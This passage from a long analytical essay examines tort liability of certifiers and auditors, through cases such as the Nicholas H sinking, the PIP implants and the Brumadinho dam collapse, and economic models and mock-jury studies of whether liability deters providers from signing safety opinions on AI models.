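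In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed a woman to sue Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, for negligent misrepresentation after she slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". The woman alleged that Hearst had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly. The court relied on section 311 of the Restatement, under which someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable if another person reasonably acts on it and physical harm results, either to that person or to someone else whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger.

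Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court replied that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested examiner with special knowledge, so it could be liable for a careless opinion as well as a careless statement of fact. The seal promised only a replacement or refund for defective products, but the court held that this did not limit damages for an injury. A sentence restricting a provider's report to named readers works fairly well against investors, but it could therefore give the provider much less protection against an injured person.

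The court rejected strict liability, which would have made Hearst pay even if it had been careful. The seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples of the shoes, so the court would not hold it responsible for a fault in one pair. As in *Hempstead*, the court ruled before trial and decided only that the claim could proceed.

Later California rulings limit this kind of claim. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal dismissed a reader's claim over a product advertised in the magazine because the magazine had not endorsed it. The law firm Severson describes a buyer's claim over poultry that a certifier had allegedly labelled falsely as humanely raised. The buyer had suffered no physical injury, so they could not rely on Section 311 and had to meet the narrower test for financial losses.

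### Ship surveyors

Classification societies inspect ships to decide whether they meet the society's standards. Owners pay for the inspections because an unclassed ship is very hard to insure or charter. *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd*, decided by the House of Lords in 1995, concerned the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship that developed cracks in its hull in February 1986 and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for the Japanese society NKK recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected because this meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. The surveyor then accepted temporary repairs, and the ship sailed on 2 March. The new welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank a week after leaving port.

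Nobody died, but the cargo was worth more than $6 million. The law capped the shipowners' liability according to the size of the ship, so the cargo owners recovered about $500,000 from them and sued NKK for the rest. For the purposes of the ruling, both sides assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that his carelessness had caused the loss.

The judges held, by four votes to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn wrote that the shipowners were mainly responsible for the ship and that NKK had a lesser role. He thought a duty would upset an international system that divided the risks between shipowners and cargo owners, both of whom bought insurance on that basis. He also gave weight to NKK's status as a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea. He feared that such bodies, if held liable, might become defensive and sometimes refuse to survey "the very vessels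 which most urgently require independent examination".

This is the shipping version of the concern in *Bily* that auditors would avoid new industries, and it had as little evidence behind it. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, noted that hospitals are also charitable and still have to pay for their negligence. He viewed an NKK executive's doubt that the society could survive such claims "with a good deal of scepticism", because nobody had given the court evidence about the cost of insurance.

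Lord Lloyd also thought the surveyor had nearly complete control in practice. The surveyor could not legally stop the ship, but it would not have sailed if he had kept to his first recommendation. Lord Lloyd considered it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives were at risk. The majority did not have to decide that question, so the ruling is weak protection for a certifier whose mistake kills someone. According to Mondaq, a Greek judge later found the technical director of the Hellenic Register of Shipping guilty of negligence over the *Iron Antonis*, which sank in 1994, killing all 24 crew.

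Courts reached opposite results in claims against two classification societies after oil spills. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, weeks after the Italian society RINA had surveyed it and kept it in class. French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution and held it liable for damages alongside the shipowner and others. France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, upheld this in 2012 and found that RINA had been reckless. That year, a federal appeals court in New York rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed the tanker *Prestige* before it sank off Galicia in 2002. Spain did not have enough evidence that the society had been reckless, so the court did not decide whether the society owed Spain a duty.

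### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had assessed PIP's quality system, as European law required before PIP could sell the implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Claimants argued that the invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

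In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that certifiers in this position have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if they have evidence that a device may not comply, they must do whatever is necessary to meet their obligations. The court added that certifiers are involved in order to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

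Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Ms Schmitt's claim later that year because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. In another case in 2020, the same court accepted that patients could in principle sue a careless certifier, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the Cour de cassation reopened the claims in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. French and German courts reached different conclusions about the same certifier and fraud mainly because they disagreed about what the certifier should have noticed.

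The EU court's rule resembles an auditor's duty in limited assurance to do more work when something looks wrong. For AI, the equivalent of the silicone invoices might be computing records that show too little activity for the tests a developer claims to have run.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam collapsed at Vale's iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable four months earlier. Brazilian rules required Vale to submit such a declaration from a specialist auditor twice a year, and to stop operating the dam if it could not, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

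The prosecutors' evidence includes internal TÜV SÜD emails from May 2018. In one widely reported email, an engineer wrote that the dam would probably fall below the minimum safety factor of 1.3 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. He wrote that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign, and that refusing would shut the mine immediately. He expected Vale to push the firm to sign anyway. The firm later calculated a factor of 1.09 and declared the dam stable.

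Prosecutors allege that Vale executives pressed an engineer to sign "or risk losing the contract", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They also say that a manager in Germany knew about the problem. Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, also investigated. CGU's *Parecer Conjur 377/2022* (2022) quotes a finding that staff of both companies used the declarations to hide the dam's critical condition from the authorities and the public. CGU's *Nota Técnica 2449/2024* (2024) concluded that two TÜV SÜD companies should face administrative penalties for certifying an unsafe dam, and that they had committed some of the acts jointly with Vale.

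TÜV SÜD, the German parent company, denies responsibility. It says that it took no part in issuing the declarations and that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them. It also says that the declarations followed Brazilian rules and that government inspectors raised no concerns two months before the collapse.

No criminal court has yet ruled on the prosecutors' claims. A trial of 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD on charges including homicide opened in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). ECCHR is a human rights group that filed a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD in Germany. The Brazilian federal court TRF6 (2026) has scheduled hearings for the accused into September 2027. Prosecutors in Munich had not brought charges by December 2026, when hearings in a separate civil case resumed there.

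In the civil case, about 1,500 relatives, survivors and others, along with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million. Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm, says in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that the court is applying Brazilian law. The court wants to find out what the German manager knew and whether that was enough for him to judge the dam's stability. A Brazilian engineer testified on 2 December that colleagues had seen the manager as a kind of superior, according to dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (2026). But the engineer also said that he and the manager had not discussed technical questions. A decision is unlikely before 2027.

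If the prosecutors are right, fear of liability did not stop the engineers from signing a very doubtful declaration. They knew that people worked and lived below the dam, and they could easily have foreseen that signing a false declaration might lead to prosecution. But Vale could punish a refusal at once, whereas a lawsuit would come only if the dam failed, which the signers may have thought unlikely. Even after it failed, the claimants have waited almost eight years for a ruling. Liability probably deters less when the penalty is uncertain and distant, particularly if signers also worry about losing a client.

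The Brumadinho case does not show how often liability prevents bad certificates, because refusals that keep people safe rarely make the news. Prosecutors say other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam. Those certifiers worked under the same law as TÜV SÜD, so the law alone cannot explain why they raised concerns while TÜV SÜD signed the certificate.

### An injury claim over model X

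Suppose a hospital chooses model X after reading an auditor's opinion that the developer followed its release procedure. In fact, the developer's staff skipped a required test of medical advice, and the auditor carelessly missed the omission. The model then recommends a fatal dose, and the patient's family sues the auditor.

Their case depends first on what the provider agreed to do, and probably less on whether it gave reasonable or limited assurance. If the procedure existed to protect patients, the provider should probably have recognised that its own work protected them too, which section 324A requires. If the developer hired it only to check whether five managers had signed a form, the provider could argue that it had never agreed to protect anyone. A precise claim is easier to assure and tends to bring a narrower duty.

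The family has a good argument on reliance because the hospital acted on the opinion, and section 311 covers patients whom the provider should have expected its error to endanger. Reliance by the developer is harder to prove. If its managers knew that staff had skipped the test, trust in the opinion was not their reason for releasing the model. Reliance by Vale is also hard to prove if it knew the dam was unsafe, though the authorities and the people below the dam could still have relied on the declaration.

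A provider's control over a model affects both duty and causation. Providers usually cannot stop a release or withdraw a model. If a provider's opinion is voluntary, it can argue that the developer would have released the model anyway, and on the narrow Delaware view its carelessness may not have increased the risk. This argument is much weaker if a law or contract forbids release without a clean opinion. The provider would then resemble the surveyor of the *Nicholas H* or the signers at Brumadinho, where the claimants say that a refusal would have led to evacuations and warnings. Making safety opinions compulsory could therefore give them more influence and expose the people who sign them to more claims.

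A provider might also argue that its public role protects it from liability, especially if it is a non-profit. This helped NKK, but *Hempstead* allowed a claim against UL, also a non-profit. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that RINA could not avoid a lawsuit over a ferry disaster just because it had certified the ship on behalf of Panama, unless it had exercised public powers. Lord Steyn's strongest reason for protecting NKK was also specific to shipping, where cargo owners had already agreed to limits on liability and could insure the rest, whereas a patient has made no such agreement with an AI developer.

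### When a criminal misuses the model

Causation is much harder to prove if a criminal uses model X to attack the hospital's computers and a patient dies. Suppose the procedure required a test of whether the model would help with cyberattacks, staff skipped it, and the provider again missed the gap. The patient's family would have to prove several things:

- A careful examination would have discovered the missing test.
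- The developer would then have run the test, found the weakness, and fixed it or delayed the release.
- The attacker would have failed, or done less damage, without model X.

Causation may be the hardest element to prove. The attacker might have used another company's model or already had the necessary skills. Logs of the attacker's conversations could show what help the model gave, but not what the attacker would have done without it. The developer may also have changed the model since the provider examined it.

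The provider could also argue that the attacker's crime breaks the causal link between the provider's mistake and the death. American courts often accept this argument when the crime was hard to foresee. But under section 449 of the Restatement, a crime does not excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against that kind of crime. A provider that had given an opinion that safeguards against cyberattacks work could not easily argue that a cyberattack was hard to foresee. Its argument would be much stronger if its opinion had been about whether the model gives accurate medical advice.

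In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (California Court of Appeal, 1989), an attacker shot and killed a guest at a motel listed in an automobile club's guidebook. His family argued that the club should have checked the motel's security or warned readers about the area. The claim failed because the guidebook contained no statement about security. An assurance provider that reports only on a model's medical accuracy could similarly argue, after a cyberattack involving the model, that it had made no statement about cyber risk, at least against a claim that it had misled someone.

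A provider worried about claims from victims might agree to say that the developer ran its misuse tests, but refuse to say that the safeguards prevent serious misuse. The broader statement would expose the provider to more of these claims. It would also require a definition of serious misuse and evidence about attackers who try to defeat the safeguards, so a refusal would be weak evidence that liability was the obstacle.

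## Economic models and laboratory experiments on the decision to sign

A provider that considers signing an opinion on model X has to weigh a fairly certain profit against a small chance of an enormous bill. Economists have modelled this choice for company auditors. In a simplified version, the provider signs if

F ≥ C + p × s × min(D, K) + R

F is the fee and C is the cost of the work. The opinion is wrong with probability p, and a court then holds the provider liable with probability s. D is the damages. K is the most the provider can pay or a court can make it pay, which depends on its assets, its insurance and any liability cap. The term min(D, K) is the smaller of D and K. R is the expected cost of ruin beyond the damages, such as the income that partners lose when their firm closes.

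### A worked example

Suppose a provider charges $6 million for an opinion that costs it $4 million to prepare. It thinks there is a 2% chance that the opinion is wrong and, if it is, a 25% chance that a court holds the provider liable for $10 billion in damages. These numbers are illustrative, though the fee is in line with the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expected high assurance to cost.

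The chance of having to pay is 2% × 25%, or 0.5%. If the provider could pay the full $10 billion, its expected liability would be $50 million, 25 times its $2 million margin, and the provider would need a fee of at least $54 million. If its assets and insurance total only $100 million, its expected liability is $500,000 and it expects to make $1.5 million. Leaving aside any concern about ruin, it signs as long as it has less than $400 million to lose.

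A cap on damages matters most to a rich provider. A $100 million cap could persuade a multibillion-dollar accounting firm to sign, but it wouldn't change anything for a firm that has only $100 million. The cap also doesn't limit legal fees, which a provider may have to pay even if its opinion was right. A 3% chance of a lawsuit that costs $20 million to defend would add $600,000 to C.

If the developer withholds its logs, the chance of error, p, might be 30% instead of 2%. The expected liability of the provider with $100 million then rises to $7.5 million, and a fee of $11.5 million would still cover it. But ISAE 3000 would not let the provider give reasonable assurance with so much doubt, whatever the fee. If the criteria are vague, p may not have a definite value. The condition therefore describes when a provider is willing to sign, but not whether it should.

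### How the provider chooses between strong and weak opinions

Suppose the provider could instead offer limited assurance on the same claim for a fee of $2.5 million, at a cost of $1.5 million. It does less work and misses more errors, which raises the chance of a wrong conclusion to 4%. But it has promised less, so a court is less likely to blame it, and s falls to 5%. The chance of having to pay is then 0.2%.

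| Most the provider can pay (K) | Expected profit, reasonable assurance | Expected profit, limited assurance | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | Reasonable assurance |
| $350 million | $0.25 million | $0.3 million | Limited assurance |
| $450 million | –$0.25 million | $0.1 million | Limited assurance |
| $1 billion | –$3 million | –$1 million | No opinion |
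| $10 billion or more | –$48 million | –$19 million | No opinion |

The evidence and criteria are the same in every row. The provider switches from reasonable to limited assurance when its exposure reaches about $333 million, and stops signing at $500 million. Differences in liability alone can therefore determine whether a provider gives reasonable assurance, gives limited assurance or refuses to sign.

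But rising liability doesn't have to push the provider toward limited assurance. In this example, limited assurance earns half as much before liability, so it becomes the better choice only if it cuts the chance of paying by more than half. If the weaker wording reduced that chance by a third, the provider would go straight from signing strong opinions to signing none. A market with many limited assurance reports and few strong ones fits the liability explanation only if providers believe weaker wording protects them quite well.

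The table also suggests that the providers most willing to sign strong opinions may be those with the least money behind them.

### Providers with little to lose

A small testing company with $5 million in assets would have an expected liability of $25,000 on the opinion about model X. It could profitably sign for a fee just above the cost of the work. If the opinion were wrong and readers lost $10 billion, the company could pay them at most 0.05% of their loss.

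Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if they can cause more harm than their assets would cover. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how such parties behave. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. It may therefore take up activities it should avoid, and take too little care when doing them.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where ℓ is the loss. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for every accident it causes, injurers with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with assets. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care pays nothing, so it may take the efficient level of care even if its assets are well below the possible loss.

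A hypothetical example shows why strict liability and negligence give assurance providers different incentives. Suppose a hasty job costs $1 million and produces a wrong opinion 10% of the time, while a proper job costs $4 million and produces one 2% of the time. Half of the wrong opinions for which the law makes the provider liable lead to successful lawsuits. Under strict liability, a proper job cuts the chance of paying damages from 5% to 1%, which justifies the extra $3 million only if the provider has at least $75 million to lose. Under negligence, a proper job cuts the chance from 5% to zero, so $60 million is enough. The negligence result assumes that courts can recognise a proper job, which may be optimistic for AI safety because the profession has hardly agreed on what a proper job involves.

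Shavell also assumed that care takes effort but no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money, with strict liability leading to more care than negligence. One reason might be that a bankrupt company would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so it doesn't bear their full cost. An AI safety audit mostly costs money, for staff and computing, so Shavell's case for negligence may not carry over.

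A judgment-proof provider also has little reason to buy insurance. Shavell pointed out that if an injurer with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For a provider with $100 million that insures against a $10 billion claim, the share is 99%. In Shavell's model, risk-averse injurers buy no cover if their assets are below a critical level, and risk-neutral injurers never buy any.

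Shavell found that requiring insurance improves care only if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured injurer has no reason to take any care. An insurer of AI auditors could easily check whether a provider had kept its logs, but not whether an experienced tester had really tried to break the model. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, added that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets even when their participation would be worthwhile. Many specialist AI testers are small, so this could be a serious drawback.

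Allowing firms to limit their owners' liability can also change who does audits. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) models what happens once auditors can incorporate. In the model, the wealthiest auditors incorporate, take money out of their companies and earn higher profits, while the least wealthy earn less or leave the market. A law that lets AI auditors shelter their assets might therefore bring in large firms, but with less money behind each opinion than their size suggests.

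AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related objection to proposals for independent organisations to verify AI developers' safety. It argues that these organisations would have no money at stake, while an insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents would want an accurate rating. A judgment-proof provider also has little money at stake, even if it is legally liable, because it has few assets to pay damages with.

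### When fear of ruin reverses the result

A lawsuit that takes all of a firm's assets usually also puts it out of business. Suppose the provider with $100 million in assets has a profitable business in other audits, and its partners value the future income from that business at $400 million, on top of those assets. A 0.5% chance of losing that income is an expected loss of $2 million, which is more than the $1.5 million they expected to make from the opinion, so they refuse to give it. They would refuse whenever they valued the future income at more than $300 million.

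The testing company with $5 million may have no comparable business to protect, and its founders could close it and start another. So the risk of the same lawsuit can deter one provider from signing and barely affect another, even if neither could pay more than a small part of the damages. Risk-averse partners will refuse at an even lower risk of being sued, because they won't accept a small average profit in return for a chance of losing everything.

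To address fear of ruin, a cap has to be low enough for the firm to survive paying it. For the provider with $100 million, a $20 million cap might be low enough, but a $100 million cap would not. With a $20 million cap, however, the provider's expected liability is only $100,000, so it has even less financial reason to be careful. If another $1 million of testing would halve the chance of error, and readers lose $10 billion whenever the opinion is wrong, the testing would save readers $100 million on average but save the provider only $50,000. Only its reputation, its professional standards or a regulator could then give the provider a reason to do the testing.

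### Who pays for the liability

So far the fee has stayed fixed, which is unrealistic. *The Pricing of Audit Services* (Simunic, 1980) models an auditor's cost as the resources it uses plus the losses it expects from later claims. An auditor can reduce those losses by working more, and does so as long as an extra dollar of work saves more than a dollar of expected losses. In a competitive market, the fee covers both parts of the cost. On this view, the provider with $10 billion to lose would quote $54 million rather than refuse outright, and the developer would decide whether the opinion was worth that much.

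*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) showed that an audit fee depends on both the information users get about the company and their claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to have been substandard. This claim resembles an insurance policy. With the illustrative numbers, it is worth $50 million if the provider can pay in full and $500,000 if the provider has $100 million. Users would therefore pay more for the same opinion from a richer firm, even if a poorer one did equally good work.

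Laux and Newman (2010), in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, used a similar idea to test the accounting profession's claim that liability makes auditors reject risky clients. In their model, an entrepreneur needs investors' money for a project. The auditor spends resources evaluating the entrepreneur before accepting or rejecting the engagement, and sometimes rejects good clients. If it accepts, it chooses how thoroughly to audit.

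Higher damages, on their own, make rejection less likely in this model. If investors expect to recover $50 million more on average from the auditor, they give the entrepreneur terms that are $50 million better, and the entrepreneur can pass the money to the auditor as a higher fee. Laux and Newman call this the triangle effect. Higher damages also improve the audit, which makes the project more valuable because investors make better decisions. The entrepreneur is then more eager to hire an auditor and raises the fee by more than the extra damages. The better-paid auditor evaluates clients more carefully and turns away fewer good ones.

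Costs to the auditor that don't compensate investors have the opposite effect. In a 2009 summary of the work, Laux and Newman listed lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and damage to the auditor's reputation. These costs raise the client's audit fee, but investors don't offer the client better terms in return, so auditors reject more clients. Stricter law increases both kinds of cost because it makes a successful lawsuit more likely. The rejection rate is therefore U-shaped, lowest under moderately strict law and higher under very weak or very strict law.

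If this is right, capping damages could make refusals more common, and making litigation cheaper or faster would be a better way to reduce them. But I would not expect the result to hold for AI safety opinions without some changes, because the triangle depends on investors who understand the claim, can collect on it, and deal with the developer.

A patient harmed by model X never negotiated with the developer, so never gave it better terms in return for a claim on the auditor. Damages owed to patients therefore work like lawyers' fees in the economic model, raising the auditor's fee with nothing to offset the increase. The partners' lost income if a huge claim closes the firm has the same effect. Liability to investors in a public offering may thus be less of an obstacle than its size suggests, while liability to injured strangers may be more of one.

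### Strict but limited liability for gatekeepers

In legal scholarship, a gatekeeper is an outsider, such as an auditor, whose certification investors rely on. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) argued that reputation is an asset like any other, which a gatekeeper may run down when a client pays enough. Most legal scholars, he wrote, had long assumed that reputation would keep gatekeepers honest, because an auditor that approves false accounts loses future clients. Tuch (2017) noted in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that liability has recognised flaws too, since gatekeepers may work harder to escape it than to prevent wrongdoing, and they depend financially on the companies they are supposed to monitor.

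*Auditor Reputation Concerns, Legal Liability, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2015) presents a model in which liability can weaken the effect of reputation. A lax negligence standard can lead auditors to work less than they would with no liability. This could matter for AI safety, where the first professional standards may well be undemanding.

Partnoy (2001) argued in *Proposal for a Modified Strict Liability Regime* that Congress should remove the due diligence defence from Section 11 and make experts strictly liable. Each expert would choose in advance what percentage of the company's liability to take on, above a legal minimum. The law professor John Coffee also favoured strict liability, but capped at a multiple, for example ten times, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the client. Under both proposals, courts would avoid the expense of deciding whether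 the gatekeeper had been careful enough, and the gatekeeper would know roughly what it stood to lose.

Coffee's cap for the opinion on model X would be $60 million. Even if every wrong opinion led to payment, the provider's expected liability would be $1.2 million, and it would sign. Partnoy used 5% as an example of a minimum share of damages, which would be $500 million on damages of $10 billion. The expected liability would then be $10 million, and the provider would need a fee of at least $14 million.

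Coffee thought that making gatekeepers pay a percentage of damages could bankrupt them. Partnoy answered that companies pay far less in settlements than investors lose on the stock market. Securities class actions settled for an average of $24.3 million in 2002, and the largest settlement he listed was Cendant's $3.5 billion. Since the average audit fee in one sample was $1.3 million, he estimated that liability of ten times revenue would cost auditors about as much overall as they were already paying. Coffee's worry looks more serious for auditors of a frontier developer than it did in 2004. In the earlier example of an offering with a $45 billion limit on damages, a 5% share would be $2.25 billion.

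Partnoy objected mainly that the revenue cap does not depend on the size of the harm. A gatekeeper would owe the same multiple of revenue for a small fraud as for a huge one, so it would take too much care over small frauds and too little over huge ones. He also pointed out that a gatekeeper could not easily charge more for a risky client, because a higher fee would raise the cap on its liability.

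If the provider must pay ten times its fee whenever an opinion is wrong, it breaks even when F = C ÷ (1 – 10p), where F is the fee, C is the cost of the work and p is the chance that the opinion is wrong. For work costing $4 million, it needs a fee of $5 million if it thinks that chance is 2%, and $8 million at 5%. At 10% no fee is high enough until the cap reaches the full damages, when liability stops rising with the fee. Partnoy saw this as a defect, but it might be an advantage for safety opinions, because a developer could not get a provider to sign a doubtful opinion just by offering a higher fee.

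The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman had earlier objected that strict liability would deter gatekeepers too much and that, at the extreme, nobody would do the job. Partnoy thought his limits solved this problem, but no legislature has tried them on auditors in the form he proposed.

He also discussed a counterargument from Ronald Gilson and Kraakman, who suggested that good investment banks may want liability because careless rivals cannot afford to accept it. If one AI auditor has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and another has a 5% chance, the expected cost of the same exposure is ten times as high for the second. A careful firm could therefore show that it is careful by being willing to accept liability. A low statutory cap on every firm's liability would make this harder.

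### Laboratory markets

Experimental economists have used small artificial markets to study how people behave under different liability rules. *Negligence versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (Dopuch and King, 1990), a working paper that led to a 1992 article, compared negligence with strict liability. *An Experimental Investigation of Alternative Damage-Sharing Liability Regimes with an Auditing Perspective* (Dopuch, King and Schatzberg, 1994) examined ways a legal system can divide damages among those responsible.

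King and Schwartz (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, tested four legal regimes by combining each liability rule with two ways of calculating damages. One calculation covered investors' out-of-pocket losses, and the other did not depend on how much they had invested. The distinction matters because an auditor that refunds investors' losses also insures them, which may lead them to invest too much. King and Schwartz studied the effect on society as a whole and why participants departed from the theoretical predictions.

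*Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* (Zhang, Church and Ackert, 1998) has the design closest to the signing condition. Participants acted as sellers of audits and submitted sealed offers to computerised buyers. Those who won the work chose low or high effort, which affected their direct cost and the litigation cost they might face. Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments of six sessions each and varied how uncertain participants were about the expected litigation cost.

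An AI auditor faces an extreme form of that uncertainty. The provider in the worked example knew that p was 2% and s was 25%, but a real provider has no record of past claims over safety opinions from which to estimate either number. If it estimates its chance of paying at 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the most it will put at risk rises from $400 million to $2 billion. Two equally honest and careful firms could therefore make opposite decisions about the same engagement.

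Laboratory markets are good at isolating the effect of a rule, because the experimenter can change it and hold everything else constant. They are much worse at reproducing fear of ruin. Participants are often students playing for modest sums, and they are in effect judgment-proof, because an experimenter can hardly leave them in debt. They also have no firm, licence or career to lose, so their willingness to accept a risk is weak evidence of what the partners of an accounting firm would do.

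### Auditors who read vague standards cautiously

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked practising auditors to judge a client's accounting choice under a standard that left room for interpretation, and varied how risky the client was for the audit firm. The auditors tended to accept the aggressive treatment the client preferred when the risk was moderate, and to insist on a conservative one when it was high. In both situations they interpreted the standard in a way that supported their decision.

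This experiment is some of the most useful evidence that fear of lawsuits can look like a problem with the criteria. A provider that fears a lawsuit might sincerely conclude that "adequate testing" is too vague to support an opinion, when it might have found the phrase clear enough if it felt safe. But the auditors in the experiment were choosing between accounting treatments, and a decision to turn down a whole engagement might work differently.

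### What mock jurors blame auditors for

The value of s depends on how judges and juries react after something goes wrong. In mock-jury experiments, participants read about a failed audit and decide how much the auditor was to blame.

Better work should protect an auditor from negligence liability, which depends on whether the audit met the required standard. Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, tested this and found that jurors may apply a higher standard when they know the failure had severe consequences.

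For a safety opinion, s therefore probably rises with D. A court might be 10% likely to blame the provider after a $100 million loss and 50% likely after a $10 billion loss, even if the provider did the same work. A provider that multiplied the average chance of liability by the average damages would underestimate its exposure, because it would be most likely to have to pay for the worst accidents.

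Bigus and Georgiou modelled how auditors respond to judges with this kind of hindsight bias. If the bias is mild, auditors work harder than is worthwhile and charge for it. If it is strong enough, they stop trying to satisfy the judge and choose the lower level of effort that minimises the sum of their own costs and expected damages. The model concerns effort, but some firms might plausibly refuse to sign at that point.

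In *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability?*, Reffett (2010) found that mock jurors were more likely to blame auditors for missing a fraud if the auditors had investigated the risk of it than if they had not. Reffett's explanation was that jurors can more easily imagine an auditor catching the fraud if the auditor was already looking in the right place.

Suppose another round of tests on model X reduces the chance of a wrong opinion from 2% to 1.5%, but the record of those tests raises the chance of liability after a failure from 25% to 35%. The provider's overall chance of paying rises from 0.5% to 0.525%. The tests make the opinion more reliable but leave the provider worse off, even before it pays for them. A provider in this position might prefer an agreed list of checks, with no duty to look further.

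Still, a provider would be unwise to do less work because of this result. An auditor that ignores an obvious risk may breach its professional standards, and a plaintiff's lawyer would point that out. Gies College of Business (2025) advises auditors to do more than auditing standards require so that they miss fewer errors.

*The effect of audit opinion signature on a jury's perception of negligence* used a scenario involving fraud and found that participants assessed more negligence when the audit partner signed by name than when the partner signed the firm's name. Firm size made no significant difference. The results suggested that trust explained the effect, perhaps because readers feel that a named person has made them a promise. Requiring the lead assessor of an AI developer to sign by name might therefore make people more reluctant to take that role, even if the firm pays all the damages.

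New technology could raise jurors' expectations in a similar way. Auditors can now use software to check every transaction instead of a sample, but they caution that this does not increase the assurance they can give about the accounts as a whole. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* (2020) examined whether jurors treat the method as a sign of audit quality when they judge negligence. An AI safety assessor could likewise search every log in a release file and still miss that staff had recorded a test they never ran. Jurors might find that hard to accept after such a complete search.

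Mock jurors usually decide from a short written case, while real jurors hear weeks of testimony, see how the lawyers present the evidence and argue with each other. Most lawsuits also settle before they reach a jury. Gies College of Business (2024) described a study by researchers including Mark Peecher and Dan Zhou, which drew on the insights of audit litigators to examine how trial preparation affects the outcome. Peecher and Zhou concluded that jurors with a strong hometown bias tend to side with a local company against an outside audit firm. A small assessor giving a harsh report on a large San Francisco developer might keep this in mind if the developer could sue it there.

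Peecher and Zhou (2025) also argued that auditors systematically underestimate their litigation risk because they focus on audit quality and overlook other things that affect a trial. This counts against the theory that fear of lawsuits makes auditors refuse work, since a provider relies on its own estimate of s. If that estimate is too low, the provider will sign opinions that it would refuse if it understood the courts better. But the finding comes from an established profession with many audits and few trials. Firms entering a new field, whose lawyers have read about disasters costing ten billion dollars, could easily overestimate the risk.

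These experiments mostly varied the quality of the work, the outcome or the form of the report. A more useful experiment on the choice between reasonable and limited assurance would show jurors the same failure and change only the level of assurance. The worked example assumed that limited assurance lowers s from 25% to 5%. If jurors ignored the difference in wording and s stayed at 25%, the chance of paying would be 1%, twice as high as for reasonable assurance, because the provider would have missed more errors. A provider with $100 million at stake would only break even on a limited assurance report, and would do better to give reasonable assurance or turn the work down.

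## Statistical studies of how financial auditors respond to liability

The rules on suing auditors have changed several times since the 1980s, and researchers have used these changes to study how audit firms behave when lawsuits become more or less likely. An auditor that fears a lawsuit can do more work, word its report more cautiously or refuse the client. Most studies measure the wording, because listed companies publish their audit reports, while auditors keep their working papers private and rarely disclose which clients they turned down.

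### The going-concern warning

A US auditor must warn readers in its report if it has substantial doubt about whether a client can survive the next year, even if the accounts are accurate. Auditors call a report with this warning a going-concern opinion. The auditor still gives reasonable assurance on the accounts, so the warning is more like a caveat to a strong opinion than a move to limited assurance.

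Clients dislike going-concern warnings, which may lead investors to sell their shares and lenders to ask for their money back. A client that receives one may look for another auditor. But if the auditor gives no warning and the company fails, investors have an obvious complaint, and they often sue even though the auditing standard offers auditors some protection. Under the standard, as quoted in the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities*, readers should not treat silence as assurance that the company will survive, and a later failure does not in itself show inadequate work.

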